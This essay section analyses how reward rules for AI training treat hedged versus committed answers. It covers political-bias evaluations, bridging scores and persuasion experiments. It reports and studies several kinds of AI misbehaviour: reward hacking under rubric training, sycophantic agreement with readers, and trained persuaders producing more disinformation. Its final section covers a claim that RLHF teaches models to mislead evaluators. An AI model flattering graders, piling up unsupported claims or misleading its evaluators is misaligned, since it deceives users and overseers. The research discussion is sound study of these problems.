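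A judge could instead distinguish useful caution from evasive caution. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which language models play several expert roles and write yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer. The model playing the linguist is instructed to notice whether hedging is appropriate caution or hides uncertainty, and to write criteria for how well an answer's confidence is calibrated. The system then merges the roles' criteria into one list. Judging hedges this way sounds fairer to careful philosophers than banning them outright, but it is harder to apply because the judge has to decide how much confidence the arguments justify, and rival schools may disagree about that.

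Criteria can also encourage answers that survey positions, even if they don't mention hedging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, 90.2% of the available credit was for including something and 8.6% was for avoiding something. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria that required including something, up from 27.6%, but its rate on those that required avoiding something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, although the analysis doesn't establish that the criteria caused this.

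Suppose a rubric for an essay on Newcomb's problem awards one point for each of five arguments and one for a verdict. A survey that covers all five arguments without a verdict would get five of the six points. An essay that states a verdict and develops two of the arguments in depth would get three, even if philosophers from both camps thought it was better. A model trained on this rubric would do best by listing all five arguments and adding a verdict at the end, whether or not the arguments supported it. Counting stated verdicts would then make the model look committed, even though its essays were still surveys.

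### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure political balance

In late 2025, two large AI companies published measures of political bias, which show what the companies want their models to do when people disagree.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The two prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposing sides, for example by asking for an argument in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A language model then grades the answers for even-handedness (whether the two answers are equally helpful), opposing perspectives (whether an answer acknowledges the other side) and refusals (how often the tested model refuses).

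A model can be even-handed without hedging by writing two equally forceful one-sided essays. The results suggest that even-handedness and hedging don't always go together. Anthropic gives opposing-perspectives scores only for the four models that acknowledged the other side most often, so the other two must have scored lower.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Ran with a system prompt |
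|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | No |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | No |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness but was one of the two models that acknowledged opposing views least often. Llama 4 acknowledged them more often but treated the two sides much less consistently.

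The "opposing perspectives" metric measures hedging. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a grader that rates hedging from 1, for a direct argument, to 5, for an answer so hedged that its position is hard to discern. The reported percentage is roughly the share of answers rated 4 or 5. A grading prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses the same kind of scale and counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging. Under this definition, a committed essay that takes objections seriously could get a 4. The 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 therefore doesn't show how many of its answers lacked a verdict.

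The scores also depend on the grader. Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic checked some results with GPT-5. GPT-5 apparently classed answers as hedged much more readily than Claude. To match its verdicts, Anthropic had to count answers as hedged when Claude gave only a 10% probability to a rating of 4 or 5, instead of the usual 50%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that, when grading even-handedness, Claude puts more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers are comparable in substance and presentation. A June 2026 copy of the documentation still labels the evaluation as version 1, although Anthropic and its competitors have replaced the models in the table.

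OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that penalises one-sidedness more directly. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model deducts points for five faults. Two of these are presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own and emphasising one side where there are several legitimate viewpoints. The second doesn't apply if the user has asked for only one side. A third is refusing to engage without a good reason, so a model can't score well by saying nothing.

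If someone asks whether abortion should be legal, a survey of the main positions would score well under these criteria. An essay that argues for one answer in the model's own voice would lose points for expressing an opinion, and perhaps for uneven coverage, even if every human reader preferred it. OpenAI based the criteria on its written standards for how its models should behave, not on a vote among graders. It found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. OpenAI built the evaluation to help test and train its models, but it doesn't explain how the scores affect training.

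### Why balanced answers from deployed models are weak evidence

A commercial model's answer to a contested question is weak evidence for the hedging prediction. If the model replies with a survey of positions, that might be an effect of training on merged human grades, or the company may have told the model to give balanced answers.

Anthropic discourages Claude from taking sides on contested questions in at least two ways. In the system prompt, which Claude reads before a conversation on Anthropic's website, Anthropic tells it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to present several perspectives when there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic says this prompt can make a substantial difference. Since early 2024, it has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait, for controversial political and social topics, is to "discuss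 different perspectives without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". A reward based on this trait would favour surveys of different views even if human graders preferred committed essays.

The table of Anthropic's results fits this explanation. The four models that acknowledged opposing views most often were the four that ran with a system prompt. With only six models, which differ in many other ways, this could easily be a coincidence. The DeepMind experiment gives stronger evidence that a prompt can change how direct a model is. When the researchers put four randomly chosen example answers in the original model's prompt, indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 1.0% without any training. (Acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%, so these examples were hardly an improvement overall.)

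Companies also want balance for reasons unrelated to grading. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to trust Claude. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) cites pressure from politicians in both parties and a July 2025 US executive order meant to keep "woke" AI systems out of government.

An explicit instruction to be balanced makes a survey weaker evidence that merged grades push models towards surveys. Suppose we start out 50% confident that merged grades have this effect. Without the instruction, a model might write a survey 80% of the time if they do and 30% of the time if they don't, so seeing a survey would raise our confidence to about 73%. With the instruction, those rates might be 95% and 85%, and seeing a survey would raise our confidence only to about 53%. These rates are invented, but the evidence is weaker whenever the instruction would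 produce balanced answers by itself.

Comparing topics doesn't show whether a model hedges because its graders disagreed or because its company asked for balance. Graders are most likely to disagree about subjects such as abortion and immigration, and companies ask for balance on the same subjects. A model that surveys positions on abortion but answers arithmetic questions directly could be doing so for either reason.

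Newcomb's problem is a better test because philosophers disagree about it but it isn't political. The published instructions don't clearly apply to it, so a survey of answers to it would be somewhat stronger evidence for the hedging prediction. But a habit of balance learned from political questions might spread to decision theory, just as directness spread from novels to everyday advice. Removing the system prompt would help only a little, because the model would keep whatever it learned from training on character traits.

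Direct answers from a deployed model are also weak evidence against the hedging prediction. Kimi K2 might recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because Moonshot's criteria required a single answer, even if the human preferences behind its judge favoured answers that survey the competing views. To isolate the effect of merging grades, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on grades combined in different ways, while keeping the prompts and written criteria the same.

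## How distributional and school-specific rewards work

Developers can train a judge to predict the distribution of grades an essay would receive, or a separate grade from each school of thought, instead of a single merged grade. But to train a policy, they must still turn these predictions into a single reward, and the rule they use determines whether a survey essay scores higher than a committed one. Several natural rules reproduce the average that the developers were trying to avoid.

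### Predicting a spread of grades

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two kinds of judge that predict a spread of scores for each text. The first predicts an average and a standard deviation. The second divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each a probability. If half the graders would give an essay on Newcomb's problem a 9 and the other half a 3, the second judge can put half its probability on each grade. The first can only predict a bell curve centered on 6, a grade that nobody would give. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* lists a third approach, an ensemble of reward models.

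Both of Siththaranjan and colleagues' judges learn from comparisons. In the bell-curve version, the probability that a grader prefers essay a to essay b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where μ is an essay's average, σ is its standard deviation and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A wide spread pulls the probability towards one half. An essay that often beats strong rivals and often loses to weak ones will therefore get a large σ. Doubling every μ and every σ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how many points apart two essays are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale by adding two rough quality labels.

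A predicted spread also doesn't record who gave which grade. A good essay for taking both boxes and a good essay for taking one could have identical spreads, although opposite halves of the panel admire them. This can distort what a judge learns from comparisons. Suppose one school grades two essays for taking both boxes 9 and 8.5, and the other school grades them 3 and 2.5. Every grader prefers the first essay. But the judge treats the two essays' grades as independent draws, so with the correct spreads it would predict only a 75% chance that the first essay wins. To match the graders' unanimous choice, it would have to understate how much they disagree about each essay.

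A predicted spread can still reveal that a panel is divided when nobody recorded the graders' schools. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts. For their bell-curve judge, the share was 0.89 with only helpfulness labels and 0.77 with only harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two. A low share for philosophical essays might indicate rival schools, though erratic grading would lower it too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated judgments can help researchers distinguish ambiguous items from stable differences between people or groups. It also suggests testing whether a model reproduces the correlations between annotators' answers, which would reveal whether a judge had confused the two camps on Newcomb's problem.

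A method that needs fewer resources keeps one score per text but adjusts the gaps between scores to reflect disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model, Llama 3 70B, to vote ten times on each pair of answers in a reward model's training data. They turned the votes into a margin of 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight to two and 0 for an even split. A larger margin meant the reward model needed a wider gap between the two scores, in favor of the preferred answer, to achieve the same fit in training. This addresses a fault in earlier reward models, which scored contested pairs about as far apart as uncontested ones.

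To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for questions with several acceptable answers, but hardly changed for questions with a single correct answer (0.802 to 0.799). Each dataset had only 25 pairs, and results varied between them, with the correlation rising by 0.186 on one and falling by 0.040 on another.

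This method wouldn't protect committed essays. If a divided panel prefers the survey essay by six votes to four, scoring by the margin reduces the survey's lead but still ranks it first. The ten votes also come from running one model repeatedly, so they measure how much that model's answers vary. A model that consistently favors one answer to Newcomb's problem might vote ten to none, even though the problem divides philosophers.

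### Predicting one grade per school

If developers have recorded each grader's school, they can fit a separate judge to each school or give a single judge the school's name along with the essay. If they haven't, they can try to infer the groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models, assigns each grader to the one that best predicts that grader's choices, refits each model to its assigned graders, and repeats. In a test with 60 graders from two groups with different preferences, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated all the graders by following written descriptions of what each group liked, and philosophers are unlikely to be so consistent.

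Many philosophers also accept or lean towards more than one ethical theory, so they don't always belong to one group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that could accommodate them. It learns a small number of shared reward components and gives each annotator their own weights on those components. Someone drawn to both deontology and virtue ethics could have half their weight on a component that rewards respect for duties and half on one that rewards attention to character. But the components are learned from patterns in the choices, so they need not match any theory that philosophers would recognise.

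Separate predictions matter most for small schools. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on equal numbers of graders from two simulated groups, it predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the larger group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

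### Turning the predictions into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each essay, so the scores from different schools have to be combined. Suppose causal decision theorists give one essay a 9 and evidential decision theorists give it a 3, while both give another essay a 6.5. Which essay ranks higher depends on how the two schools are weighted. *Hidden Consensus* warns that a method designed to respect diverse preferences can still lose that diversity at this step if it reduces several acceptable answers to one target.

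The table applies the simplest rules to the grades from the earlier worked example, with two schools of equal size.

| Reward | Essay for taking both boxes | Survey essay | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the schools' grades | 6 | 6.5 | Survey |
| Lowest school's grade | 3 | 6.5 | Survey |
| Highest school's grade | 9 | 6.5 | Committed |
| Causal decision theorists' grade | 9 | 6.5 | Committed |

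If developers average a predicted spread of grades, they get the same number that an ordinary judge would have learned from averaged grades, so predicting the spread achieves nothing. For example, in the jailbreak experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the judge that predicted a probability for each score preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of prompts when used without the cautious 1st-percentile rule. This was worse than the ordinary reward model.

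Scoring each essay by the lowest grade any school gives it widens the survey's lead from 0.5 points under averaging to 3.5. The committed essay can then win only if its opponents give it more than 6.5. A developer might want this rule for a public statement that every school has to find acceptable, but it is a poor way to encourage anyone to defend a thesis.

Using the highest grade has the opposite effect, because a low grade from one school no longer reduces the reward. If the judge predicts a spread of grades without naming schools, using a high percentile has a similar effect. At the 75th percentile, the committed essay scores 9 as long as its own school makes up more than a quarter of the graders. But these rules also remove the incentive to answer opponents well, since an essay with grades of 9 and 1 would beat one that both schools gave 8.5.

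The highest-grade rule is also sensitive to errors in the judge's predictions. If the predictions for ten schools have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest prediction for the survey would average about 8.0, although every school's true grade is 6.5. The committed essay would still average about 9, since errors rarely lift a 3 above a 9. Its lead would therefore shrink from 2.5 points to about 1, and would shrink further with more schools.

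### Drawing a school at random or naming one

Another option is to pick a school at random for each essay and use only that school's predicted grade as the reward. If the policy doesn't know which school will grade its essay, it can't tailor the essay to that school. An essay for taking both boxes gets 9 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 6, while the survey gets 6.5 every time. The policy therefore learns to write surveys, just as it would from averaged grades, although the varying rewards make learning noisier.

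With three equally likely schools that hold different views, the committed essay would average only 5. Developers recover the ordinary average of the whole panel if they draw schools in proportion to their share of the graders, but give small schools extra weight if they draw every school equally often. The school is again hidden context, but now it is hidden from the policy instead of the judge.

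The result changes if the developers put the school's name in the policy's prompt. The policy can then argue for taking both boxes when the prompt names causal decision theorists and for taking one when it names evidential decision theorists. Each essay gets a 9, and surveys score lower. Whether the policy learns to argue well for each school or merely to please it is a separate question. The developers must also decide what to do when a user names no school. If they include prompts without a school in training and pick the grading school at random, the reward will favour surveys again on those prompts.

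An essay can disagree with the school named in its prompt. For example, a prompt could ask for a defence of taking both boxes and say that evidential decision theorists will grade it. If all the essays being compared have to defend the same thesis, they carry roughly the same disagreement penalty, so the penalty no longer favours surveys. The highest grade should then go to the essay that opponents find hardest to dismiss. This only works if the judge also enforces the instruction to defend the thesis. Otherwise, the policy could still gain by ignoring it.

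### Whether judges follow a named set of values

A school-specific reward depends on the judge applying that school's standards. Developers could train a judge on grades from the school's own philosophers, but philosophers' time is expensive, so developers might instead describe the school to a general-purpose model and ask it to grade accordingly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges follow descriptions of a reader.

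The researchers built 288 reader profiles by combining 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 combinations of stylistic tastes. A language model wrote pairs of answers to 24 questions on subjects such as religion, family and immigration. In some pairs the answers expressed different values, and in others they differed only in style. The researchers then had six judges (four general-purpose language models and two reward models) predict which answer each reader would prefer.

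With no information about the reader, the best judge chose correctly 42% of the time. With the full profile of about 200 statements of values and four of style, its accuracy rose to about 75%. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. That last figure partly reflects the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only questions on which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given the relevant facts. Still, the comparison suggests the judges' main difficulty was finding the relevant statements in a long profile. A developer might get better results by telling a judge exactly how Kantians assess a particular kind of argument than by giving it a long account of Kantian ethics.

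The judges also tended to follow a reader's taste in style over the reader's values. When one answer matched the reader's values and the other matched the reader's taste in style, and the judges weren't told which mattered more, they chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. The preference remained when the researchers shortened the profile to four statements of each kind. A judge told to grade for causal decision theorists who like concise prose might therefore prefer a short essay that argues for taking one box to a longer essay that argues for taking both. Asking judges to reason before choosing helped GPT-4.1 mini follow values by 5 to 6 points and Qwen 2.5 7B by 2 to 4 points, but it didn't help the other two language models tested this way.

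Even without a profile, the judges leaned towards secular answers and, in most cases, longer ones. The paper is inconsistent about confidence. Its results single out GPT-4.1 mini as preferring confident answers, but its discussion attributes a preference for wordy and confident answers to five of the six judges.

These experiments don't directly test whether a judge would choose a committed essay over a survey. Some pairs may involve a similar choice, since the less suitable answer on topics such as abortion could just be more neutral, but Ghate and colleagues don't report those pairs separately. The values also came from survey questions that ordinary people can answer in a few words. It is much easier to tell whether an answer fits the belief that God is important in one's life than whether it meets a philosophical school's standards for a good argument, so accuracy on essays could be lower.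 On the other hand, all six judges are small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may be better at using long profiles.

### Training for the least satisfied school

Chakraborty and colleagues use their separate reward models for max-min training, which tries to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In each round, they estimate every group's average reward from the policy's current answers, then train the policy on the reward of the group with the lowest average, which may differ from round to round.

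This rule takes the lowest of the schools' average grades over many answers, rather than the lowest grade on each essay. A policy that always defends taking both boxes averages 9 from causal decision theorists and 3 from evidential ones, so it scores 3. A policy that defends each side half the time averages 6 from both schools, so it scores 6. The survey averages 6.5 from both and still wins, but only by half a point. If opponents gave a committed essay 5 instead of 3, alternating between the sides would score 7 and beat the survey, while the survey would still win by 6.5 to 5 if each essay received its lowest grade.

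Max-min training ignores the size of each school. If 80% of graders were causal decision theorists, ordinary averaging would favour an essay for taking both boxes over a survey, by 7.8 to 6.5. Max-min training would protect the other 20% equally, so the survey would win. Max-min training is also vulnerable to strict grading. If evidential decision theorists marked every essay two points lower, they would look dissatisfied even with good essays. The policy would then do best by writing surveys two thirds of the time and essays for taking one box the rest, which gives both schools an average of about 5.3. The strict school would gain essays for its own side by grading lower, even though its views had not changed.

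Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small early language model, with film reviews. They simulated two groups of users: 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a merged reward made the reviews positive but long, while max-min training made them positive and short. Satisfying both groups here is easier than satisfying both sides of Newcomb's problem, because an essay can't recommend both taking and leaving the transparent box.

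They then trained a larger model, Tulu 2 7B, with three pairs of simulated groups and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the original model's.

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Merged reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Merged reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

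Each figure is the share of comparisons that the trained model won by one group's standards. Under the ten-to-one merged reward, the smaller group would have been better off with the untrained model in all three cases. The gains over a merged reward from equal groups are mostly a few points on a test of just 50 prompts, so they could be due to chance. The groups' preferences may also have been easier to reconcile than those of rival schools. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training is expensive, because it requires training several reward models, and that it can be unstable when objectives compete.

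### Bridging scores

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, scores texts by whether people who usually disagree both approve of them. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe how it works. Their model predicts each rating as

overall level + rater effect + note effect + (rater's position × note's position).

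The rater effect measures how generously a person rates notes in general. The positions lie on a line that the model infers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The predicted rating rises when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, because their positions multiply to a positive number, and falls when they are on opposite sides. The note effect is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and factional support, and the system publishes a note only if this effect is high enough. In the original version, it had to reach 0.40, with ratings from 0 to 1. To keep factional support out of the note effect, the researchers set the penalty on the three general terms five times higher than the penalty on the positions.

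Essays can replace notes in this model. Suppose causal decision theorists are at +1 and evidential ones at −1, the overall level is 6, and neither school grades more generously. An essay for taking both boxes then has an essay effect of 0 and a position of 3, which gives the correct grades of 6 + 3 = 9 from causal theorists and 6 − 3 = 3 from evidential ones. A survey has an effect of 0.5 and a position of 0, so everyone gives it 6.5. Without the factional part, the committed essay gets 6 and the survey gets 6.5.

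These levels stay the same if causal decision theorists make up 80% of the panel, although the committed essay's ordinary average would rise to 7.8. Bridging therefore removes the advantage of belonging to a large school, but it keeps the disagreement penalty because the other side's low grade still pulls the essay's level down. On this panel, the committed essay would beat the survey on the average but lose to it on the bridging score, unless its opponents gave it more than 4 points. Bridging handles a strict school better than max-min training does, because the rater effect can account for a habit of marking everything two points lower.

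The calculation assumes that zero lies midway between the schools. If the model instead placed the 80% at +0.5 and the 20% at −2, so that the average grader was at zero, the same grades of 9 and 3 would imply a level of 7.8, and the large school would regain its advantage. When the collection contains similar numbers of good essays for each side, the heavier penalty on essay effects favours putting zero at the midpoint, because this lets the model give all these essays similar levels. A collection with many more essays for one side might move zero away from the midpoint.

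Wojcik and colleagues had good evidence that bridging improved fact-checking. The previous system published a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen that way were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by bridging, the reduction was 41%. That figure may be too high because the researchers used the same survey to select their algorithm, and in the next survey the reduction was about 26%. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than those from the baseline methods by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3.

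### More than two schools

A single line can represent two opposed schools, but consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists can't all be equally far from one another on it. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a similar limitation in Community Notes. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two dimensions of disagreement. The first was left against right, and they interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

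Adding a dimension wouldn't automatically help such notes. The two-dimensional model gave them the same low note effects as the one-dimensional model, and Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some may simply be less helpful. The second dimension adds a record of who supports them. The same would be true of essays. If three schools sit at the corners of a triangle centred on zero, an essay with grades of 9, 3 and 3 has a level of 5, further below the survey's 6.5 than before. A model with enough dimensions would represent the schools accurately and still give the survey a higher level.

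### Training a writer on a bridging score

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using a bridging score as a reward. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a new note, the system would calculate the note's bridging score from those predictions, and reinforcement learning would train a language model to raise that score. They warn that a simple version would find "a safe, bland optimum", and suggest also rewarding notes that are original in style or explore different lines of research. They also warn that a model could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. These two risks correspond to the rival predictions about essays, but Li and colleagues did not train a model to see which would occur.

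X has since begun using a language model to draft notes and revise them in response to raters' suggestions. The model isn't trained on the score, but its revisions show what kind of change raises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion. The note effect rose most when the suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, so on factual questions, correcting that claim can win support from both sides. Changing the thesis of an essay on Newcomb's problem is less likely to do so, because a change that satisfies one school will usually displease the other.

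## Whether training for one audience teaches argument or persuasion

If developers reward the predicted grade of one named school instead of trying to satisfy every school, the policy no longer gains by hedging. Graders from that school reward good reasoning from premises they accept, but they may also reward familiar vocabulary and conclusions they like. The policy receives only the total grade, so it will learn whichever raises that grade more easily.

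Suppose a panel of consequentialists grades essays on whether governments should let people sell a kidney. One essay estimates how many patients would survive, how sellers' health and income would change, and how many unpaid donors would stop giving. It also answers the objection that sellers would underestimate the risks. Another essay calls the market "welfare-maximising", dismisses its opponents as squeamish and declares that the benefits outweigh the costs without estimating either. The first essay would score well because it does what consequentialists think an ethical argument should do. The second might score nearly as well because it sounds consequentialist and reaches a conclusion the panel likes.

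What the policy learns first depends partly on what it already writes, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in its essays. In a simple model, the pressure towards a feature is *p*(1 − *p*) times the points it adds, where *p* is the share of essays that have it. If 40% of essays use the school's vocabulary and this adds half a point, the pressure is 0.12. If 2% contain a much better argument and this adds two points, the pressure is only about 0.04, so the policy will pick up the vocabulary first. Once 98% of essays use the vocabulary, the pressure towards it falls to about 0.01, which is less than the pressure towards better argument. Learning to flatter the judge may therefore only delay learning to argue well, provided that the judge can recognise a good argument and the policy sometimes writes one.

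### Models that already side with the reader

Language models often start out agreeing with their readers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured this at each stage of training in three small open models. In one test, a user describes their background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Some of the questions come from the PhilPapers survey. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would match them about half the time. The models matched them 71% to 72% of the time after initial training on general text, and 92% to 94% once fully trained.

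Human preferences explain only part of that rise. In two of the three models, most of it came before preference training. In one of those two, preference training added another 7.2 percentage points, mainly on the philosophy questions, which earlier training had barely affected. Yang and colleagues caution that language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the earlier training data. The test also can't show whether models hedge, because the researchers discarded answers that took neither side.

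Human raters seem to reward agreement, though not strongly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that raters in three collections of human preferences chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For contested moral and interpersonal claims, the closest category to philosophy, the differences were 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points. The large variation between collections suggests that the choice of raters and their instructions matter a great deal.

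Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They counted agreement as inappropriate when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. A prompt that names the grading school gives the policy a very short profile of its reader, so it might have a similar effect even before any training on that school's grades.

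### Training on the votes of simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. Twenty readers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between the two messages in each pair. The researchers trained each model to imitate the message most readers chose and, in a second version, to predict the readers' comments as well.

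The trained models usually beat the originals, winning up to about 57.5% of contests. Real people also chose one trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the messages became less honest in most cases, even though the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o detected each problem, before and after training that included the readers' comments.

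| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

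Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which is the experiment's headline increase of 188.6%, but it fell in Llama's posts. When El and Zou repeated the training with readers described only by traits such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation rose again. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

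The reward in this experiment was a majority vote among varied readers, and no faction controlled it, so a merged reward can also encourage persuasion. In one published example, training moved away from a bland message. The original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution without saying who threatened it, while the trained models named the "radical progressive left". However, both messages in a pair promoted the same candidate, so readers couldn't vote for the other side, and the disagreement penalty had little chance to favour blandness.

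The simulated readers also saw only the messages. When a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned, they could not tell that the detail was unsupported. Graders can check an essay's logic from the text, but they may be just as unable to check a figure about kidney donors.

### What persuades real people

In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This method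 does not retrain the chatbot, but it favours whatever the reward model has learned to predict.

With two open Llama models, selecting among draft replies increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It increased the persuasiveness of commercial models by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts varied less.

Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the chatbot information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. It is the closest technique in these experiments to borrowing a school's vocabulary, so its poor result is some evidence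 against flattery as a way to persuade.

But when told to provide information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model trying to make as many claims as it can may run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

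*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The systems had no special training for the task, only an instruction to provide information. They shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, though the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 payment to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

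The systems' main advantage was how much they could write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

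A confident tone doesn't explain the result. The AI systems used fewer hedges than the humans, but also fewer words that strengthen a claim, and their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later.

If philosophers respond in the same way, a policy trained on their grades might learn to pile up considerations rather than flatter graders. An essay with fifteen quick arguments for a kidney market could impress a grader who has time to examine only three. This tactic would work on graders from any school, so merged and school-specific rewards would both have this fault.

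### The claim that feedback teaches models to mislead

The earlier paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were correct. The evaluators were supposed to check whether the models had correctly answered questions about long stories and solved programming problems. Other researchers often cited the result as evidence that misleading behaviour can arise without anyone designing for it.

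A later re-analysis of the code found serious flaws in the set-up. In the story task, the policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, but its input included only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly 350 words. For most questions, that wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model's input included the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right, whether or not the answer was correct. In the re-run, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and invented supporting evidence.

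The re-analysts then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. In the original set-up, reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly, but now both rose. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern didn't return. Missing text was therefore a large part of the problem but perhaps not all of it.

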